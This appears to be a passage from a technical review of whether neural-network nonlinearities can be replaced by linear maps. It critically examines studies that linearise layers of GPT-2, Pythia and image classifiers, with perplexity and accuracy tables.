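Classifying a neuron does not account for the other neurons that write to the same direction. If one neuron adds 3.52 to "review" and another removes 3.52, both descriptions are correct, but their net effect is zero. In Yip and colleagues' addition network, a less artificial case, the answer emerges only from the sum over many neurons, so a perfect description of one neuron over its whole range would not contain the algorithm.

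Gating can spread a computation over neurons even more. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares small transformers that learned modular addition with and without gated layers. It measures how far each neuron's activity concentrates on particular frequencies. The average was 0.44 in an ordinary MLP layer. In a gated layer it was 0.36 for the gates and 0.37 for the values, but only 0.22 for their products. Multiplying waves mixes their frequencies:

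$$\cos p\,\cos q = \tfrac12\cos(p+q) + \tfrac12\cos(p-q).$$

A neuron with one clear frequency in its gate and another in its value therefore outputs two new frequencies. A linear readout from all the neurons together still recovered the task information with 100 per cent accuracy, whether it used the gates, the values or the products. The regularity also remained in the weights. In gated networks trained on addition modulo 113, the concentration was 0.38 when calculated from the layer's weights as a whole and 0.07 from the activations of single neurons.

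## Replacing language-model layers by linear maps

Kong and colleagues changed the activation function in selected neurons. A more drastic test is to remove the nonlinearity from a whole layer. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP layer at a time with the linear map that best approximates it and measured how much worse the model then predicted text. Balogh argues that much of the nonlinear computation is unnecessary and that some of it is harmful.

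The tests used two sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and four sizes of Pythia, a family of research models from 2023. These models are old and fairly small, and the largest has 2.8 billion parameters.

### Fitting the linear map

Deleting the GELU from a layer would leave the product of its two matrices, but a better linear substitute usually exists. Balogh ran each model on Wikipedia articles, recorded the layer's input $x_i$ and output $y_i$ at 10,000 positions, and calculated the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that minimise

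$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - Wx_i - b\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.01.$$

The first term is ordinary least squares. The second penalises large coefficients, which makes this a ridge regression. With a single input and output, both with mean zero, the fitted slope is

$$\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}.$$

$\lambda$ makes almost no difference when $x$ varies a lot. If $x$ hardly varies, the ordinary slope is one tiny number divided by another, and $\lambda$ keeps the result from becoming huge. This matters for transformer layers because some combinations of their inputs vary millions of times less than others.

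Solving for the coefficients exactly also avoids a trap that Whipp found in a similar study. For layer 1 of GPT-2, a linear map trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps explained 25 per cent of the variance, while the exact solution explained 95 per cent. (Both authors count layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second.)

The sample is a little small for the wider models. With $n$ positions and $d$ inputs, a least-squares fit typically has a squared error on new text about $n/(n-d)$ times that of the best possible linear map. This error is 11 per cent higher for GPT-2 Medium, which has 1,024 inputs, and 34 per cent higher for Pythia-2.8B, which has 2,560. The measured damage from replacing layers in the largest model is therefore probably somewhat too high.

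### The cost of one layer

The table shows the rise in perplexity when a linear map replaces one layer at every position and the rest of the model is unchanged.

| Model | Layers tested | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | all 36 | 0.38% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 117.9% (layer 2) |
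| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513.2% (layer 0) |

In GPT-2 Large, the worst replacement raises perplexity only from 30.6 to 31.7. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first layer raises it from 17.7 to about 109, but replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 raises it by less than 4 per cent. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers with increases below 4 per cent, but the table shows none for Pythia-160M or Pythia-1B.

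It is unclear why the two families differ. In GPT-2, attention runs first and the MLP layer works on its result. In Pythia, both work on the same input at once, and Balogh suspects that this leaves more of the nonlinear computation to the MLP layer. The families also encode word positions differently, and no experiment separates these possible causes. Whipp compared GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M, which has the same width, depth and activation function. A linear map explained 95 per cent of the variance of layer 1 in GPT-2 but 45 per cent in Pythia. Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear a layer is. The comparison rules out GELU as the explanation, but it can't rule out architecture, because the two models also differ in the arrangement of attention and MLP layers that Balogh suspects is the cause.

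### A low cost does not make a layer linear

If a layer adds little to the residual stream, or later layers make little use of what it adds, even a bad substitute does little damage. Whipp measured both how well the linear maps fit and how much they raised perplexity, and a better fit often did not mean a smaller rise. In layer 0 of llama-160m, a linear map explains 96 per cent of the variance, but using it raises perplexity by 76, nearly tripling it. In two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, linear maps explain only 4 to 7 per cent of the variance, but using them raises perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1 points from a baseline of 19.8.

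The obvious comparison is with deleting the layer. If deletion harmed performance only slightly more than the linear map did, the layer would be unimportant rather than nearly linear. Balogh doesn't report that comparison for these six models.

A few outputs with very large variance can dominate the overall figure for variance explained. In layer 2 of GPT-2, a linear map explains 99.6 per cent of the variance overall but only 16 per cent for the median output, because one direction in the output accounts for nearly the whole score. Layer 0 of Pythia-160M is close to linear across more of its outputs, with 92 per cent explained overall and 89 per cent for the median output. Whipp found that profiles on a novel and a book of mathematical puzzles each correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with those on Wikipedia, so the choice of text explains little of the difference between models.

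Both studies tested Pythia-160M. Their results agree for layer 2, where Balogh's 118 per cent increase is about 53 points of perplexity and Whipp found 56. They differ for layer 0, where Balogh's 16.9 per cent is about 8 points and Whipp found 52. The studies used different samples and lengths of text, which may or may not explain the gap.

Of the models in the two studies, TinyLlama is the closest to a current one, because it has the gated SiLU layers that newer models use. It was also the least linear model that Whipp examined, although the fit must have suffered from having too little data, with at most 30,000 recorded positions for 2,048 inputs. Balogh acknowledges not having tested Llama or Mistral. Kong and colleagues doubled the perplexity of recent Llama and Mistral models by changing only the negative gates of 2 per cent of the neurons, so it would be rash to assume that linear maps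 can replace layers in newer models with as little damage as in GPT-2.

### A gate for each position

Balogh then used a small classifier to choose between the linear map and the full layer at each position in the text. This gate computes $s(w\cdot x + c)$, where $s$ is the sigmoid, and selects the linear map if the result is above 0.5. It has 1,025 parameters in GPT-2 Medium, and gates with more parameters worked no better.

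To train the gate, one needs to know where the linear map does harm. A model's loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For every position, Balogh calculated

$$\delta = \text{loss with the linear map} - \text{loss with the full layer}.$$

Positions where $\delta$ was at or below its median were labelled "linear is fine", and the rest "needs the full layer". In GPT-2, the trained gates sent 25 to 56 per cent of positions to the linear map, and perplexity rose by less than 1 per cent.

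The labels mark half of all positions as suitable for the linear map regardless of what the layer does, or a quarter where the map almost never helps, so these shares don't estimate how much of the computation is linear. Choosing positions at random would also look good in a layer where replacement does little harm. If replacing every position worsens performance by 2 per cent, replacing a random 40 per cent should worsen it by about 0.8 per cent.

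The gates are weak classifiers. Their AUC is between 0.54 and 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the probability that a gate scores a random "fine" position higher than a random position of the other kind. The gates still seem to beat random choice on perplexity. The last column below is an estimate for layer 0 that assumes the loss grows in proportion to the number of positions replaced.

| Model | Cost at all positions | Share sent to linear map | Cost with gate | Same share at random |
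|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.77% | 53.5% | 0.43% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 16.9% | 18.0% | 1.57% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5% | 34.9% | 1.29% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 27.1% | 8.2% | 0.13% | 2.0% |

A weak classifier can help this much because the harm is concentrated at a few positions. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium the median $\delta$ is 0.003, but at 5 per cent of positions it is at least 0.45, so the correct token loses over a third of its probability. These positions add at least 0.0225 to the average loss, which is roughly the whole increase from replacing the layer. The increases and decreases elsewhere must nearly cancel, so a gate that keeps the original layer at even some of the worst positions avoids much of the increase.

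A small $\delta$ doesn't show that a layer is near-linear at a position, though Balogh calls such positions near-linear. The next word may be so easy to predict that $\delta$ stays small even when the layer's output is wrong.

At 4 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium, the gated model had lower perplexity than the original, by at most 0.10 per cent. Balogh takes this as a sign that the full layer overfits. But the test text had only 12,000 positions, and the large values of $\delta$ in layer 12 imply a sampling error of about 0.1 per cent for a full replacement. Balogh also reports the best of several gates for each layer, which makes small improvements more likely to appear. In GPT-2 Large, the gated model had lower perplexity at 11 of 36 layers, by at most 0.25 per cent.

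A linear map needs about an eighth of the multiplications of a full MLP layer. Balogh calculates from this that gates in 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium would save 21 per cent of the model's computation. The paper describes switching on all these gates at once, but it does not report the resulting perplexity or any measured gain in speed.

### Predicting the need from the word

Thirteen features, including a word's frequency and part of speech, together explained at most 1.3 per cent of the variance of $\delta$ in the three layers tested. Whether a token is a function word, such as "the" or "of", has almost no correlation with $\delta$: 0.002 in layer 1 of GPT-2 Medium and 0.05 in layer 23. The gates had at first appeared to follow a simple rule because their direction in input space correlated with whether a token was a function word, with a strength between 0.18 and 0.62.

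Balogh also listed the 221 tokens for which the full layer 12 seemed to matter most, those with an average $\delta$ above 0.05 over at least ten occurrences. In other Wikipedia articles, 149 of these tokens occurred often enough to check. Only 47 still met the criterion, and for 40 the linear map was better than the full layer. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.041. On LAMBADA, a test made of passages from fiction, it was −0.062.

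The lists clearly don't transfer, but chance may be part of the reason. When $\delta$ is as uneven as in layer 12, an average over ten occurrences has an uncertainty of at least 0.03, not far from the threshold of 0.05. Many tokens could have entered the list by chance, which would make the correlation low even if the nonlinearity mattered more for some words than for others.

Another test gave the gate only part of its usual input. One version used only the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before any layer has acted, and another used the usual input minus that embedding.

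| Layer of GPT-2 Medium | Whole input | Embedding only | Remainder only | "Token type" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.607 |

These AUCs don't support Balogh's conclusion that the need for nonlinearity depends entirely on context. The embedding does nearly as well as the whole input in layers 1 and 12, and a gate that Balogh labels "token type" does about as well in every layer. The remainder also contains whatever earlier layers computed from the token, so it isn't pure context. It seems safer to say that nothing in the table predicts $\delta$ well.

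Averages over groups of positions can still differ a lot. In the study of GPT-2 Small discussed earlier, Balogh removed the last MLP layer at selected positions. Removal raised perplexity by 10.1 per cent where all seven of the layer's usually active neurons were on, and by 43.3 per cent where some were off. This also removed the linear part of the layer, so the experiment measures the need for the whole layer, not for its activation function alone.

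### Several layers at once

Replacing many layers together can raise perplexity far more than the results for single layers suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 with a linear map raises perplexity by at most 2.5 per cent. If these increases simply multiplied, replacing all twelve layers would raise it by no more than 34 per cent. When Balogh replaced them together, it rose by 246 per cent. Each linear map approximates its layer on the inputs of the intact model, but after the first replacement the later layers receive different inputs.

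Further training repairs some of the damage. Balogh replaced the twelve layers one by one, starting in the middle, and trained the rest of the model for 50 steps after each replacement. Perplexity began at 27.2, fell to 24.7 with two linear layers, returned to 27.2 with five, and ended at 46.7 with twelve. Balogh infers from the early fall that the nonlinear layers in the middle had been "actively harmful".

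Fine-tuning is a simpler explanation for the improvement. Whipp points out that GPT-2's original training data did not include Wikipedia, so a little fine-tuning on Wikipedia text improves its score on such text whether or not any layer is linear. Nearly all of the improvement came with the first replacement and the first 50 training steps.

In a longer experiment, Balogh replaced layers 10 to 13 with linear maps, kept those maps fixed, and trained the rest of the model on a much larger sample of Wikipedia. In a second phase, Balogh restored the original nonlinear layers and trained only new gates that mixed each layer's output with that of its linear map.

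| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.98 | |
| Four linear layers, before training | 27.09 | +17.9% |
| Four linear layers, 2,000 steps | 20.64 | −10.2% |
| Four linear layers, training continued | 19.9 | −13.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no linear layers | 19.6 | −14.8% |
| Gated mixture | 19.00 | −17.3% |

The model without the four nonlinear layers did slightly worse than the one that kept them, which is evidence that the layers were not harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning also accounts for about 85 per cent of the gated model's gain.

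The remaining 15 per cent is poor evidence of harm, because the gated model still gives its nonlinear layers an average weight of 36 per cent. It also has about four million more parameters than the fine-tuned control. In addition, the model multiplies the output of each linear map by a weight that depends on the input, which makes the linear path nonlinear. Balogh reports a single run on one model.

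Performance on other text got worse. On LAMBADA, the model with four linear layers had 38.6 per cent higher perplexity than the original after 2,000 fine-tuning steps. The increase was already 36.7 per cent before any fine-tuning, so the replacement must have caused most of it at that point. Balogh nevertheless attributes the final increase to specialisation on Wikipedia and not to the linear maps. The gated model was 19.7 per cent worse than the original on LAMBADA, but without a figure for the ordinary fine-tuned model, one can't tell how much of that comes from training on Wikipedia alone.

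Whipp ran a similar control on one layer at a time, training only that layer for 200 steps. GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 64.3 to 57.3 with a linear map in layer 1, but it fell to 43.6 when the original layer got the same training. The original layer also did better in the other two cases, layer 10 of GPT-2 and layer 1 of llama-160m.

### Gradual linearisation of image classifiers

Instead of fitting a substitute afterwards, one can push a network's own activation functions towards a straight line. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, did this with a ReLU whose negative side has an adjustable slope $\alpha$:

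$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \alpha\,\min(0, x).$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is ReLU, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the identity. Each channel of the network has its own slope. The training loss includes the penalty $\omega\sum_i\lvert 1-\alpha_i\rvert^{1/2}$, where $\omega$ sets its strength. The square root makes the pull stronger as a slope approaches 1, so channels tend to go all the way. Once a slope passes 0.99, the channel becomes linear for good. (*Selective Network Linearization for Efficient Private Inference* (2022) had used a similar switch for every single neuron, for a setting in which the number of ReLUs determines the cost of running a network.)

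The table shows the accuracy of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. The last column shows the accuracy of new networks in which the same channels were linear from the start.

| Network and data | Original | Linearised after training | Linear from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| ResNet56 without shortcuts, CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
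| PyramidNet110, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 69.9% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| ResNet56 without shortcuts, CIFAR-100 | 56.7% | 54.8% | 45.3% |

On the easier data, it hardly matters when the channels are made linear. On CIFAR-100, the network without shortcuts loses about two points if its channels become linear after training and more than eleven if they are linear from the start. (A shortcut adds a block's input to its output, as a transformer's residual stream does.)

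In another experiment, Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff made 80 per cent of the channels linear at different points in training. The networks performed better the later this was done, and most of the difference arose within the first 15 passes through the data. A small translation transformer showed the same pattern. These networks apparently need many of their ReLUs to find good weights and can then do without them. *Exploring the Development of Complexity over Depth and Time* cites studies in which networks start out close to linear and become more complex as they train, so the early need for ReLUs is not due to a complicated early function.

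This weakens Balogh's proposal, based on the GPT-2 results, to build language models with linear middle layers from the start. A layer that is easy to replace in a finished model may have needed its nonlinearity during training.

Networks of different widths and depths ended up with a similar nonlinear core. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff measured its depth by counting the nonlinear units on an average path from input to output, giving a block and the shortcut around it equal weight. An ordinary ResNet56 has about 28 such units on an average path. One linearised version with only 2.7 still classified 90.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks trained on harder datasets kept a deeper core. But the count treats a unit with a slope of 0.9 like a full ReLU, so it is a poor measure of how nonlinear the network's function is, much as Gamba and colleagues found for the number of linear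 regions.

The location of the nonlinear core also differs. In classifiers without shortcuts, the remaining nonlinear channels formed one block in the middle of the network, and many other layers became completely linear. In classifiers with shortcuts, these channels were spread over the whole depth. Neither pattern matches GPT-2 Medium or Pythia-2.8B, where replacing the middle layers harmed performance least. Because training continued to change the weights along with the slopes, the linearised classifiers may compute their answers differently from the originals.

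### Activation functions free to become linear

In these experiments a penalty pushed the slopes towards 1. Bachmann (2026), in *dynActivation*, let training choose. Each layer has two adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and applies

$$f(x) = (\alpha-\beta)\,\sigma(x) + \beta x,$$

where $\sigma$ is a standard activation function, usually Mish, another smooth relative of ReLU. Far to the right the curve has slope $\alpha$, and far to the left it has slope $\beta$. If the two are equal, the layer is linear.

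Bachmann trained a 50-layer network without shortcuts on the MNIST digits.

| Layers | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | 1.05 to 1.39 | −0.14 to −0.06 |
| 14–30 | 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| 30–45 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| 46–49 | 0.06 to 0.76 | −0.20 to 0.39 |

The early layers stayed close to Mish, the middle and deep layers became almost linear, and the last few varied. Networks of this kind stayed above 95 per cent accuracy at every depth from 1 to 75 layers, while ReLU networks fell below 80 per cent at about 25 layers. Bachmann suggests the linear layers act as shortcuts, so the 50-layer network behaves like one with about 20. That is plausible for an easy task in a network with far more layers than the task requires. GPT-2 and Pythia already have shortcuts, so this reason for layers to become linear does not apply to them.

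The activation functions also don't always drift towards linearity. In another of Bachmann's experiments, the averages over the layers settled at $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta = -0.08$, which is still close to Mish. A penalty on both numbers shrank them to 0.13 and 0.01. A curve with those slopes is a smaller copy of Mish, which the next layer's weights can scale up again, although Bachmann called it nearly linear.

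Bachmann also adapted the idea to the gated layers of a small language model. After 5,620 training steps, the adapted model had a perplexity of 4.05, compared with 4.51 for the standard version. After 34,300 steps, their perplexities were practically equal, at 3.806 and 3.809.
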